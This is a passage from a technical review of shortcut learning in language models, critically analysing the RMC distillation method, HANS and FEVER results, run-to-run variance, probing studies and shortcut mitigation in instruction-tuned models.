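| Focal loss | 55.6 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 90.3 | 1.089 |
| Just Train Twice | 55.7 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 47.0 | 32.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 1.083 |
| RMC | 57.8 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 47.0 | 33.4 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 90.5 | 1.041 |

RMC raised MiniLM's accuracy on HANS by 6.4 points, to 57.8%. Its margin over chance was then 80% of full BERT's, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning.

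On FEVER, RMC and global smoothing have the same relative bias, 1.017, even though RMC is 1.1 and 1.2 points more accurate on the two symmetric sets. RMC is also 1.6 points more accurate on the ordinary development set, and the improvements cancel because relative bias divides the accuracy lost out of distribution by the development accuracy.

The same flaw is clearer on QQP. RMC does at least as well as global smoothing on all three QQP tests and clearly better on two, yet its relative bias is worse (1.038 against 1.032) because global smoothing has lower ordinary accuracy.

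RMC leaves MiniLM's relative bias on QQP almost unchanged, at 1.038 compared with 1.039 for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on PAWS-QQP but only 0.2 points on PAWS-Wiki, and the published bias values match an average weighted by size, in which the 8,000 PAWS-Wiki pairs count almost twelve times as much as the 677 PAWS-QQP pairs. The larger gain on PAWS-QQP is no firmer evidence of progress, since a model could achieve it by switching a random 5% or 6% of its answers from "duplicate" to "non-duplicate".

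Du and colleagues say that RMC also improves in-distribution performance. Their results support this for MiniLM, where accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MNLI, 1.1 on FEVER and 0.6 on QQP. With the pruned model, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on MNLI but fell by 0.3 on FEVER and 0.1 on QQP, so the method roughly preserves that model's performance.

### How much the difficulty degrees contribute

RMC adds a teacher, softens the targets, and varies the amount of softening by sample. The baselines allow these changes to be added one at a time. Each number in the next table is a gain in accuracy, in points, over the previous step.

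| Test and model | Distillation | Global smoothing | From global smoothing to RMC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, pruned BERT | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| HANS, MiniLM | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Symmetric v1, pruned BERT | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Symmetric v1, MiniLM | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Symmetric v2, pruned BERT | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Symmetric v2, MiniLM | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

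The last step provides more than half of the total gain on HANS and adds about one point on the symmetric sets, or roughly four to nine of the 712 samples.

If scores varied between runs as much as they did for BERT-large, the difference between two of these HANS averages has a standard error of about 2 points. Utama and colleagues found less variation with BERT-base. Their standard deviation on HANS over five runs was 1.1 points with ordinary training and 1.2 with confidence regularisation, which would give a standard error of about 0.9. The total gains on HANS are probably real by either estimate. The 2.1-point gain from the last step with pruned BERT could be chance, since it is about one standard error by the first estimate and a little over two by the second.

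Pruned models may also vary more than full ones. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned BERT to 50% sparsity with several random seeds. The resulting models did about equally well on MNLI but differed widely on the parts of HANS where the overlap rule fails. They saw the same pattern with RoBERTa.

Another problem with the comparison to global smoothing is that Du and colleagues do not report the average degree that RMC assigned. Since the scale runs up to the most unstable sample, the average is probably well below the 0.9 used for global smoothing. RMC would then soften most targets far more than global smoothing does, perhaps to around 0.89 instead of 0.98 on MNLI. Some of the gain credited to the difficulty degrees could therefore come from stronger softening overall.

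A fairer test would keep the same degrees but assign them to samples at random. Du and colleagues ran this test for LTGR, where random scores still gave more than half the gain on HANS, but they report no such test for RMC. Testing global smoothing at several strengths would also help, because 0.9 may be too weak.

Another reason for doubt is that RMC, with MiniLM, beats global smoothing by 1.0 to 1.6 points on the three ordinary development sets, where the shortcuts still work. A method that only reduced reliance on shortcuts would be unlikely to improve those scores, so RMC may partly be a better way to distil a small model in general.

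### Accuracy on hard and easy samples

To find out where the improvement comes from, Du and colleagues tested four models on the hypothesis-only split of the MNLI development set.

| Model | Hard samples | Easy samples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% sparsity, ordinary | 74.9% | 91.0% | 16.1 |
| 40% sparsity, RMC | 75.9% | 90.3% | 14.4 |
| MiniLM, ordinary | 73.2% | 90.9% | 17.7 |
| MiniLM, RMC | 74.9% | 90.6% | 15.7 |

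They report that RMC reduces the gap by 10.6% of its original size for the pruned model and 11.3% for MiniLM. The absolute reductions are 1.7 and 2.0 points.

For the pruned model, about 40% of the reduction comes from lower accuracy on easy samples. It answers about 43 more hard samples correctly but about 38 fewer easy ones, so its total number of correct answers barely changes. Combining the two groups gives an overall accuracy of about 84.0%, slightly below the 84.2% in the main results. MiniLM has a larger net gain, with about 73 more correct answers on hard samples and 16 fewer on easy ones.

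Training a model to be less sure about easy samples naturally lowers its performance on them somewhat. But the gains on hard samples are small compared with those on HANS. Du and colleagues also give no results on this split for distillation alone or for global smoothing, so the table cannot show whether the difficulty degrees caused the improvement.

### Training cost and limits

RMC takes much more training, though it does not change the size or speed of the final model. If each sparsity level needs its own run, a developer has to fine-tune seven models: five pruned ones, the teacher and the compressed model. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one run and distillation needs two. The pruned models and the teacher also have to process the whole training set once more to produce the losses and the teacher's probabilities, and each value of $\alpha$ that a developer tries requires another run of the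 compressed model. The developer can reuse the same difficulty degrees and teacher outputs for compressed models of several sizes.

Du and colleagues list the extra training time as a limitation, and suggest running the training in parallel or finding a measure of difficulty that takes less compute. They also note that they studied only pruning and distillation. Other compression methods, such as quantisation and matrix decomposition (replacing a large weight matrix with a product of smaller ones), may have different effects.

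The choice of sparsity levels could also make the samples' degrees unreliable. Du and colleagues found that training became unstable above 70% sparsity, yet they score samples at levels up to 85%. The sparsest model's losses are likely to be the furthest from the others, so they could dominate the variance. A sample's degree might then depend partly on how one unstable run turned out. Repeating the first stage with different random seeds would show how much the degrees change, but they report no such check.

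### Replications and later work

No published replication of the full method appears to exist. The closest is a comparison by Stacey and Rei (2023) in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*. They distilled BERT into the two-layer TinyBERT and trained both on SNLI. In one baseline, they raised the teacher's probabilities to the power 0.9. Every sample gets the same power, so this baseline is the compression study's global smoothing rather than RMC.

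Global smoothing made almost no difference. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy on hard SNLI samples was 60.02% with plain distillation and 60.07% with smoothing. On MNLI, which the models had not trained on, the changes were 0.01 and 0.02 points. This is consistent with the small effect of global smoothing on HANS in the compression study and strengthens the suspicion that a power of 0.9 is too close to 1 to be a demanding baseline.

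Just Train Twice scored 55.93% on hard samples in this setting, below the 56.98% from ordinary training. Stacey and Rei counted the misclassified samples six times, as the method's developers had for MNLI, whereas Du and colleagues counted them only twice. That lower weight is therefore probably not the only reason the method did poorly on Du and colleagues' compressed models.

The paper's own method gives extra weight to hard samples during distillation. It finds the samples that the student gets wrong after ordinary fine-tuning and includes each one six times when the student learns from the teacher. Accuracy on hard SNLI samples rose to 65.94%, 5.9 points above plain distillation. Accuracy on the full test set stayed at about 80.3%, so the student must have become worse on the remaining samples. On MNLI, accuracy on the full test set fell by almost 2 points.

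When Stacey and Rei used the teacher's mistakes to choose the samples instead, accuracy on hard samples reached only 60.88%. A teacher 25 times the size of the student gets many samples right that the student cannot answer. Difficulty may therefore depend on model size, which could be a problem for RMC because it gives every compressed model the same degrees. The benefit of choosing by the student's mistakes also depended on size, and was only 0.4 points with a full BERT as the student and a stronger teacher.

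Their distillation also has a filter that RMC lacks. If the teacher gets a labelled sample wrong, the student learns from it only when the teacher still gives the correct label a higher probability than the student does. In the doctor example, this would stop a confident teacher from passing the overlap rule to a student that already gives the correct label a higher probability. They found that the filter improved plain distillation, and it would be easy to add to RMC.

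Later studies have mostly cited the compression study or pursued the same goal by other means. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) lists its softened targets among the ways to make distilled models more robust. Cheng and colleagues combined eight methods with distillation, but RMC was not among them. They found three changes that narrowed the out-of-distribution gap between students and their teachers, which averaged 7.3 points with ordinary distillation. Starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced the gap to 6.5 points, distilling through a series of gradually smaller models reduced it to 5.9, and training on better data reduced it to 5.4.

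SoftLE, by He and colleagues, including Du, is the nearest successor to RMC, although it does not cite the compression study. It uses a single teacher's confidence instead of the loss variance, so it needs much less compute. Its results also depend on when the softening starts. On the first symmetric set, a full-size BERT scored 55.1% with ordinary training and 57.7% with softened labels throughout. Using ordinary labels for the first two epochs raised this to 60.3%, while using them for the last two gave 57.8%. RMC uses softened targets from the beginning, and nobody seems to have tested whether a similar delay would help.

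Adjusting the teacher for each sample is still an active idea in distillation. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) compares it with label smoothing and with a single temperature for all samples, using the same teacher and student and tuning the learning rate for each method. Adjusting for each sample's difficulty and uncertainty worked better than both. This supports the general approach, but not loss variance in particular, because the study reshapes the probabilities differently.

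*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) uses no difficulty scores. It saves a copy of the teacher from early in training, when shortcuts are likely to dominate, and trains the student to resemble the final teacher while moving away from the early one. In tests on image classifiers, it was more accurate than ordinary distillation for 12 of 13 teacher-student pairs. It needs only one extra saved model and some additional computation for each batch. The method had trouble with very small students, which may still need the simple cues it suppresses.

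## Whether better test scores mean less reliance on shortcuts

RMC raised the HANS accuracy of pruned BERT from 54.7% to 58.6%, and other objectives brought full-size BERT to about 69%. The usual interpretation is that these models rely less on word overlap. But a model can also gain accuracy by using a cue in reverse, by becoming less likely to predict a particular label, by switching to another cue, or by chance in a particular training run.

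### Reversed cues and label preferences

The first row of the table gives the average accuracy of 100 ordinary BERT models trained on MNLI in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The other rows are hypothetical.

| Model | Entailed half of HANS | Non-entailed half | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary BERT | 98% | 15% | 57% |
| The same, with a random tenth of "entailment" answers changed | 88% | 24% | 56% |
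| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overlap cue fully reversed | 0% | 100% | 50% |

All three changes raise accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS, but none of them is progress. The overall score makes this visible because HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs.

On other tests, a model could raise its score by using a shortcut in reverse. The hard part of MNLI contains only samples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that avoided this classifier's answer and guessed between the other two labels would be right about half the time, compared with a third for blind guessing. In the first symmetric FEVER set, each old claim appears only with its label reversed. A model that predicted the opposite of what the cue in the claim suggests could score two thirds, which is higher than RMC's 61.9%.

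A shift in label preference can raise even the overall HANS score. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 0.95 on entailed pairs and 0.70 on non-entailed ones, so it predicts entailment for both. If training lowers the entailment logit by 1.5 on every pair with high word overlap, the probabilities become 0.81 and 0.34, and both predictions are correct. The model has learned nothing new about word order, because it already ranked the two kinds of pair correctly and training has only shifted its effective decision threshold.

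### Variation between training runs

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 models that differed only in the starting weights of the small classification layer and the order of the training samples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. Their scores varied more on the non-entailed half of HANS, as the table shows.

| Non-entailed samples | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
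|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the premise, rearranged | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Consecutive words of the premise | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| A complete grammatical unit | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The first group has five subgroups. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. No model scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as the pair about the doctor and the actor.

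The first group makes up a sixth of the test, so its variation alone gives the full HANS score a standard deviation of about 2 points. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs of BERT. The difference between two three-run averages would then have a standard error of $1.51\sqrt{2/3} = 1.2$ points, so chance could explain differences of up to about 2.4 points. That limit rises to about 3.4 points if the variation has to be estimated from the same six runs. On the rearranged-word group, chance could explain a gap of 19 points between two such averages.

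If compressed models vary as much as full BERT, this range covers RMC's 2.1-point advantage over global smoothing with pruned BERT, but not its 4.0-point advantage with MiniLM. A study would need nine or ten runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference.

HANS has 30,000 samples, but its size does little to reduce this variation. Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts:

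$$\sigma_{acc}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \sigma_{ij}\Big)$$

Each of the $N$ samples scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of that score between runs is $\sigma_i^2$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance of the scores on two samples. The variance terms come from unrelated changes in individual answers, and the covariance terms come from answers that change together. If the answers on HANS were unrelated, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be only 0.10 points. The actual standard deviation is 15 times as large because sentences from the same template tend to be right or wrong together. By this measure, HANS is about as stable as a test of 130 unrelated samples.

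All these runs started from the same pretrained BERT. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared models whose pretraining also differed. On the non-entailed half of HANS, two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88.3% of samples, while two from different pretraining runs agreed on 81.9%. Results from one pretrained BERT may therefore not hold for another, even if researchers repeat the fine-tuning many times.

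### Reading a shortcut from the model's representations

Test accuracy measures only whether a model's answers are correct. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), Mendelson and Belinkov also examined the vector from which BERT predicts the label. They froze each fine-tuned model and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect from this vector whether the input contained a cue. The cues were full word overlap, a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise, and a negation word in the hypothesis. Half of the samples for each probe had the cue, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

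Accuracy does not show how easily a probe finds the information, so they also calculated a compression score:

$$C = \frac{L_{unif}}{L_{online}}$$

$L_{unif}$ is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's labels without the vectors, which is one bit per sample. $L_{online}$ is the number needed when the probe predicts each new block of labels after training on the earlier blocks. A higher score means that a linear probe can extract the cue more easily. The table gives results for models trained on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The HANS columns cover only non-entailed samples of the matching type.

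| Model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | Overlap: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap detector | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularisation, small-sample detector | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
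| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT detector | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

Fine-tuning made the cues easier to extract, and every debiasing method made them easier still. Increasing the strength of debiased focal loss from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 4$ also increased compression.

The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. On SNLI, confidence regularisation lowered the compression score for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but raised accuracy on the matching HANS samples from 48.4% to 62.0%. On FEVER, several of the increases were no larger than the variation between runs. Mendelson and Belinkov also report correlations between compression and OOD improvement for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six are positive, but each was calculated from only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level.

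In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurements with TinyBERT as the detector for every method. On MNLI, probe accuracy for overlap rose from 88.8% with ordinary training to 90.4% with reweighting, 92.4% with the product of experts and 93.3% with confidence regularisation. They conclude that these methods change how likely the model is to give each label when it detects the cue, but do not remove the cue. The probe results alone cannot establish that change in label preferences.

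Debiasing contrastive learning, the paper's own method, works directly on the representations, pulling together samples that share a label but differ in their shortcut features and pushing apart samples that have similar shortcut features but different labels. Probe accuracy for overlap fell to 85.4%, HANS accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.3%, and MNLI accuracy did not change. These results use the settings with the best HANS scores in the paper's comparison. With a slightly lower confidence threshold for selecting samples, the method scored 67.1% on HANS, about the same as the product of experts, which scored 67.3% but lost 2.5 points on MNLI.

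HANS accuracy can therefore improve whether the cue becomes easier or harder to extract. A model that has learned when overlap is misleading still has to detect overlap. Bhaskar and colleagues found that BERT's better answers on HANS depend on the attention heads that detect it. Mendelson and Belinkov note that easier extraction is not necessarily bad.

### Switching to another shortcut

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, object that a probe can find information that a model does not use, so they tested BERT's answers instead. They built six two-label tasks, three on number sequences and three on sentences, and planted two independent cues in each. The debiasing methods targeted only the first cue, while the second represented a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

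For each cue, they calculated how often the model's prediction matched the label the cue pointed to. A value of 0.5 means the cue had no influence. The table compares ordinary training with example reweighting on four of the tasks.

| Task | Targeted cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy on unbiased test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sequence starts with the larger number | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
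| Which sequence has the larger sum of its first five numbers | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Synonyms or antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Commonsense reasoning about pronouns | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Reweighting removed the influence of the targeted cue on all four tasks, but accuracy without the cues hardly improved. On the commonsense task, the model had not learned the real feature, so it relied entirely on the hidden cue. This would look like a success on a test that broke only the targeted cue.

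The product of experts also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, while confidence regularisation did so in only three. On synonyms and antonyms, confidence regularisation reduced the value for the targeted cue to 0.42, which suggests that the model was slightly biased against that cue. The tasks are artificial, with very clear cues, and the methods received exact information about the targeted cue. The results show that models can switch from one cue to another, but not how often they do so on MNLI or FEVER.

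### When regularisation suppresses useful features

Regularisation can also weaken features that a model needs. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied penalties on a model's feature weights, a different technique from softening the targets of particular samples. In their setup, an outcome depends on a known causal feature $C$ and an unknown one $U$:

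$$Y = \beta_c C + \beta_u U + \epsilon$$

The model also receives a shortcut $S$, and nothing marks $U$ as causal or $S$ as spurious. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. If $U$ and $S$ carry the same information, L1 may keep the shortcut and discard the causal feature.

Hong and colleagues claim that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut. Their argument works for certain combinations of features but not for each feature separately. Suppose that $Y = U$ and that the causal feature $U$ and the shortcut $S$ have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. Without a penalty, the weights on $U$ and $S$ are 1 and 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, they become 0.725 and 0.225, so the penalty reduces the weight on the causal feature and makes the model use the shortcut. Their own experiment on synthetic data also contradicts the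 claim, because L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut correlated with the unknown causal features.

They also derive conditions for removing a shortcut completely when $S = \delta_c C + \delta_u U$. The table applies when all weights and both values of $\delta$ are positive, and $r$ stands for $\delta_c/(1-\delta_u)$. EYE combines L1 and L2 penalties to favour known features.

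| Penalty | Condition for removing the shortcut |
|---|---|
| L1 | $\delta_c + \delta_u \le 1$ |
| L2 | $\beta_c\delta_c + 2\beta_u\delta_u \le 0$ (simplified), which is impossible with positive values |
| EYE | $\dfrac{2\beta_c + 2r\beta_u}{r^2+1} \ge \beta_c$ |
| Causal effect | Satisfied in the limit as the penalty on $S$ grows without bound |

Hong and colleagues say that standardising the features makes $\delta_c + \delta_u$ equal to 1, which would satisfy the L1 condition, but the sum is not generally 1. If $C$ and $U$ are unrelated and contribute equally to $S$, each $\delta$ is 0.71 and the sum is 1.41. The L1 condition also assumes a penalty on all three weights, although the paper defines the penalty without $C$. Under that definition, the condition would be $\delta_u \le 1$.

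Causal effect regularisation penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the outcome. It worked in the synthetic experiments, but the researchers had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1, so they had already identified the shortcut for the method before training began.

They also tested the penalties on a version of MNLI with two labels, entailment and contradiction. Negation words appeared in the contradictions during training but in the entailed samples during testing. Penalties above 0.01 reduced the weights on the shortcut but also harmed prediction. When the cue is reversed like this, a model that follows it scores below chance. A penalty that destroyed everything the model had learned would raise its score to chance, which would look like an improvement.

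Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, give a more favourable theory. They study how the number of reasoning steps a model takes in training, $k$, affects what it learns. They treat a model as the sum of a structured part, which works about equally well on both distributions, and a shortcut part, which does not transfer. They assume that regularisation limits the size of the shortcut part and puts only a small penalty, at most $\rho_k$, on a good structured solution. The OOD loss then satisfies

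$$C_1\,\epsilon_k \le L_{OOD} \le C_2\,(\epsilon_k + \rho_k)$$

where $\epsilon_k$ is the lowest in-distribution loss that the structured part can reach alone. In their numerical example, eight steps bring the OOD loss below 0.056, compared with at least 0.81 for one step, while the in-distribution loss is below 0.006 throughout.

The lower bound means that regularisation cannot fix a model whose structured part cannot solve the task, as with BERT on the commonsense problems. The upper bound holds only if the penalty falls mainly on the shortcut. An equal L2 penalty on $U$ and $S$ does not favour the causal feature. Xue and colleagues assume a suitable penalty and do not prove that ordinary training provides one.

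### Calibration and shortcut reliance

Several methods use a model's confidence to decide which samples contain a shortcut. Good calibration does not necessarily make that confidence more trustworthy, because a model that relies only on the shortcut can be perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of 100 samples, the best shortcut-only model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. If the shortcut becomes right only half the time, the model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy drops to 50%.

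Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this combination of good calibration and shortcut use in five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned each on eight text classification tasks for up to three epochs and averaged the results over five runs. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

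$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\big|$$

To find shortcuts, they followed Du and colleagues' word-statistics method. They counted a prediction as cued by a shortcut if any of the three words that most influenced it was among the 5% of words most associated with the predicted label.

On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-cued, yet every model had a calibration error of only 0.01. On CoLA, where models judge whether sentences are grammatical, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions (66.7%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). Bihani and Rayz conclude that models that appear better calibrated tend to rely more on shortcuts.

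The results do not support the idea that more shortcut use generally goes with better calibration. On TREC, a question classification task, BERT had the highest share of shortcut-cued predictions, 97.4%, but by far the worst calibration error, 0.39. When the five models are ranked within each task, more shortcut use goes with better calibration in three tasks and worse calibration in three others, and there is no relationship in the remaining two.

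The measure of shortcut use is also doubtful. It counts "awesome" as a shortcut for positive sentiment, though the word is good evidence of positive sentiment. The paper treats 50% as the chance level, but if the top 5% of words made up a quarter of the text, three words drawn at random from the text would include at least one of them 58% of the time. The paper also includes no OOD test, so it does not check whether the supposed shortcuts fail on other data.

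Even so, the 100-sample example shows that a well-calibrated model can rely entirely on a shortcut. SoftLE softens labels when its teacher is more than 90% confident. Calibrating that teacher would make its confidence a better estimate of in-distribution accuracy, but would not show whether the confidence came from a shortcut or from the real task. Calibration is more useful for a bias-only model, because its confidence comes almost entirely from the shortcut. Utama and colleagues found that confidence regularisation improved calibration, but this is not evidence that their model relied less on word overlap.

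### What a sound test would include

A sound test needs several OOD sets in which different cues stop predicting the label, including cues that the method does not target. A model could improve on HANS by relying on negation words instead of word overlap. Natural text from other sources would also help, because a model's predictions on samples from a few templates tend to change together.

Three runs are enough to detect large effects on HANS, but not differences of one or two points. Researchers should report the standard deviation as well as the average, and give every method the same number of runs.

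They should also choose all settings without OOD data, including the checkpoint they evaluate. Zhou and colleagues split HANS into two parts, used one to choose a checkpoint, and tested it on the other. Choosing the checkpoint this way instead of on MNLI raised average accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3%, with no change to the training method. That gain is larger than many of the differences between debiasing methods.

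Accuracy for each label would show a reversed cue or a large shift in label preference. It would not show whether a threshold shift had improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs without lowering it on entailed pairs. To check for this, researchers could measure how often a model gives entailment a higher probability on an entailed pair than on a non-entailed one, because this measure does not depend on the threshold.

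Du and colleagues report only overall accuracy in their main results for RMC, so it is unclear how much of the 3.9-point gain on HANS came from non-entailed pairs, and whether accuracy on entailed pairs fell.

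## Shortcuts in fine-tuning large generative models

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Developers usually fine-tune it on written answers, and the loss adds up the cross-entropy of every token:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the training answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. A sample can contain hundreds of tokens, and a shortcut may affect only a few of them. For example, most of a worked solution might teach a model how to add fractions, while its last line teaches the model to guess the result from a keyword in the question. A single weight for the whole sample scales both parts equally.

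The softening rule in RMC doesn't transfer directly either. In the earlier three-label example, a power of 0.5 lowered the highest probability from 0.95 to 0.76. If 100,000 other tokens shared the remaining 0.05 equally, the same power would lower the correct token's probability to 0.014, because softening raises each of the tiny probabilities. Real models put most of the remainder on a handful of tokens, so the drop would be smaller, but its size would depend on how the remainder is spread as well as on the sample's difficulty degree.

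*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys the shortcuts that appear when a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any fine-tuning. Some, such as keywords and word overlap, are familiar from BERT. Others involve the format of the prompt, the position of the answer or the style of the writing. A model can also take shortcuts in its reasoning, such as skipping the middle step of a three-step question and still giving the expected answer. According to the survey, larger models are often more prone to these shortcuts because they learn more from the examples in the prompt.

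### Shortcuts in instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning teaches a pretrained model to follow written requests, but it does not stop the model from learning a shortcut in later fine-tuning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Singh put a chosen share of the training sentences in capitals if they were negative and in lower case if they were positive. Training with this cue in 99% of sentences lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma. Ordinary sentences in this dataset are already in lower case, so a model that used only capitalisation would call them all positive and be right about half the time.

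This experiment had 2,000 training sentences, so only about 20 were unaltered. About half of those were lower-case negative sentences, which contradicted the cue. With 10,000 training sentences and the same share unaltered, Llama scored 69.6% and Gemma 61.2%. Singh also built training sets from MNLI in which the label agreed with a word-overlap rule 99% of the time. Llama then scored 95.8% on test samples that followed the rule and 81.1% on a balanced set.

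Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found shortcuts in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights after training them on MNLI, QQP, FEVER and CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of some identity groups often occur with the label "toxic". In a more extreme test, they put a marker in front of every negative film review. The 0.5-billion-weight model scored about 88% before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it scored 51% on a test set in which the marker no longer predicted the label.

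Many developers fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to each large weight matrix. Sun and Troitskii found that these small updates did not specifically limit shortcut learning on CivilComments. LoRA narrowed the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups only when it was also less accurate than full fine-tuning, because the smallest adapters had learned less overall.

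All of these models chose between labels, so the results show that newer pretrained models still learn the same kind of shortcut as older ones. They are weaker evidence of what models learn to do when writing long answers.

### ShortcutScore

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcuts in written solutions by examining each sample's gradient $g_s$, which determines how the sample changes the model's weights. They compare it with $g_V$, the average gradient on a small validation set that follows the true rule. The first signal is the alignment of the two gradients:

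$$A(s) = \cos(g_s, g_V)$$

If the alignment is low, training on the sample does little to improve the answers on the validation set. The second signal is the share of the gradient that comes from the tokens of the final answer, as opposed to the reasoning before it:

$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in ans}\lVert\nabla \ell_t\rVert}{\sum_{t \in ans\,\cup\,reason}\lVert\nabla \ell_t\rVert}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. A high share suggests that the model is learning what to answer but not how to get there. The ShortcutScore $S$ combines the two signals, and the sample's weight $w$ in the loss falls as the score rises:

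$$S(s) = \alpha\max(0,\ \tau_A - A(s)) + \beta\max(0,\ R(s) - \tau_R), \qquad w(s) = e^{-\lambda S(s)}$$

Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, $\tau_A$ to 0.3, $\tau_R$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 3. A sample with an alignment of −0.1 and 80% of its gradient on answer tokens has a score of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and a weight of 0.12. A sample with an alignment of 0.4 and 40% of its gradient on answer tokens keeps its full weight.

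In the experiments, though, the alignment was close to zero even for samples without the shortcut. An alignment of 0 gives a score of at least 0.3 and a weight of at most 0.41, so the method seems to down-weight most of the training set, with shortcut samples down-weighted somewhat more.

The method also changes the direction of the gradients, a step called gradient surgery. It halves the part that comes from answer tokens if their share is above $\tau_R$. If the alignment is below $\tau_A$, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along $g_V$. Removing it makes sense when the alignment is negative, because that part would make the validation answers worse. But the formula also removes it when the alignment is between 0 and 0.3, where it would improve them.

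Cao and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic tasks, using a model with only 3.2 million weights. One task is to decide whether $a+b$ is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether $a$ is at least 5. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the three tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.9 | 19.0 |
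| Focal loss | 68.2 | 18.2 |
| Removing samples with confidence above 0.9 | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| Removing samples estimated to be harmful | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| ShortcutScore weights only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Gradient surgery only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Weights and surgery | 92.5 | 87.9 |

The combined result is far better than the others, but it may partly reflect the chosen settings. In a search over 80 settings, the same paper reports 87.6% and 74.2% for the values it adopted, and does not explain the difference.

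The training data are also unusual because the shortcut rule supplied the labels for 70% of the samples, even where it was wrong. If $a$ and $b$ are random digits from 0 to 9, the two rules disagree on 25 of the 100 possible pairs, so about 17% of the labels would be false. Part of the task was therefore to find mislabelled samples with the help of 500 correctly labelled ones. None of the eleven listed baselines simply added those 500 to the training set.

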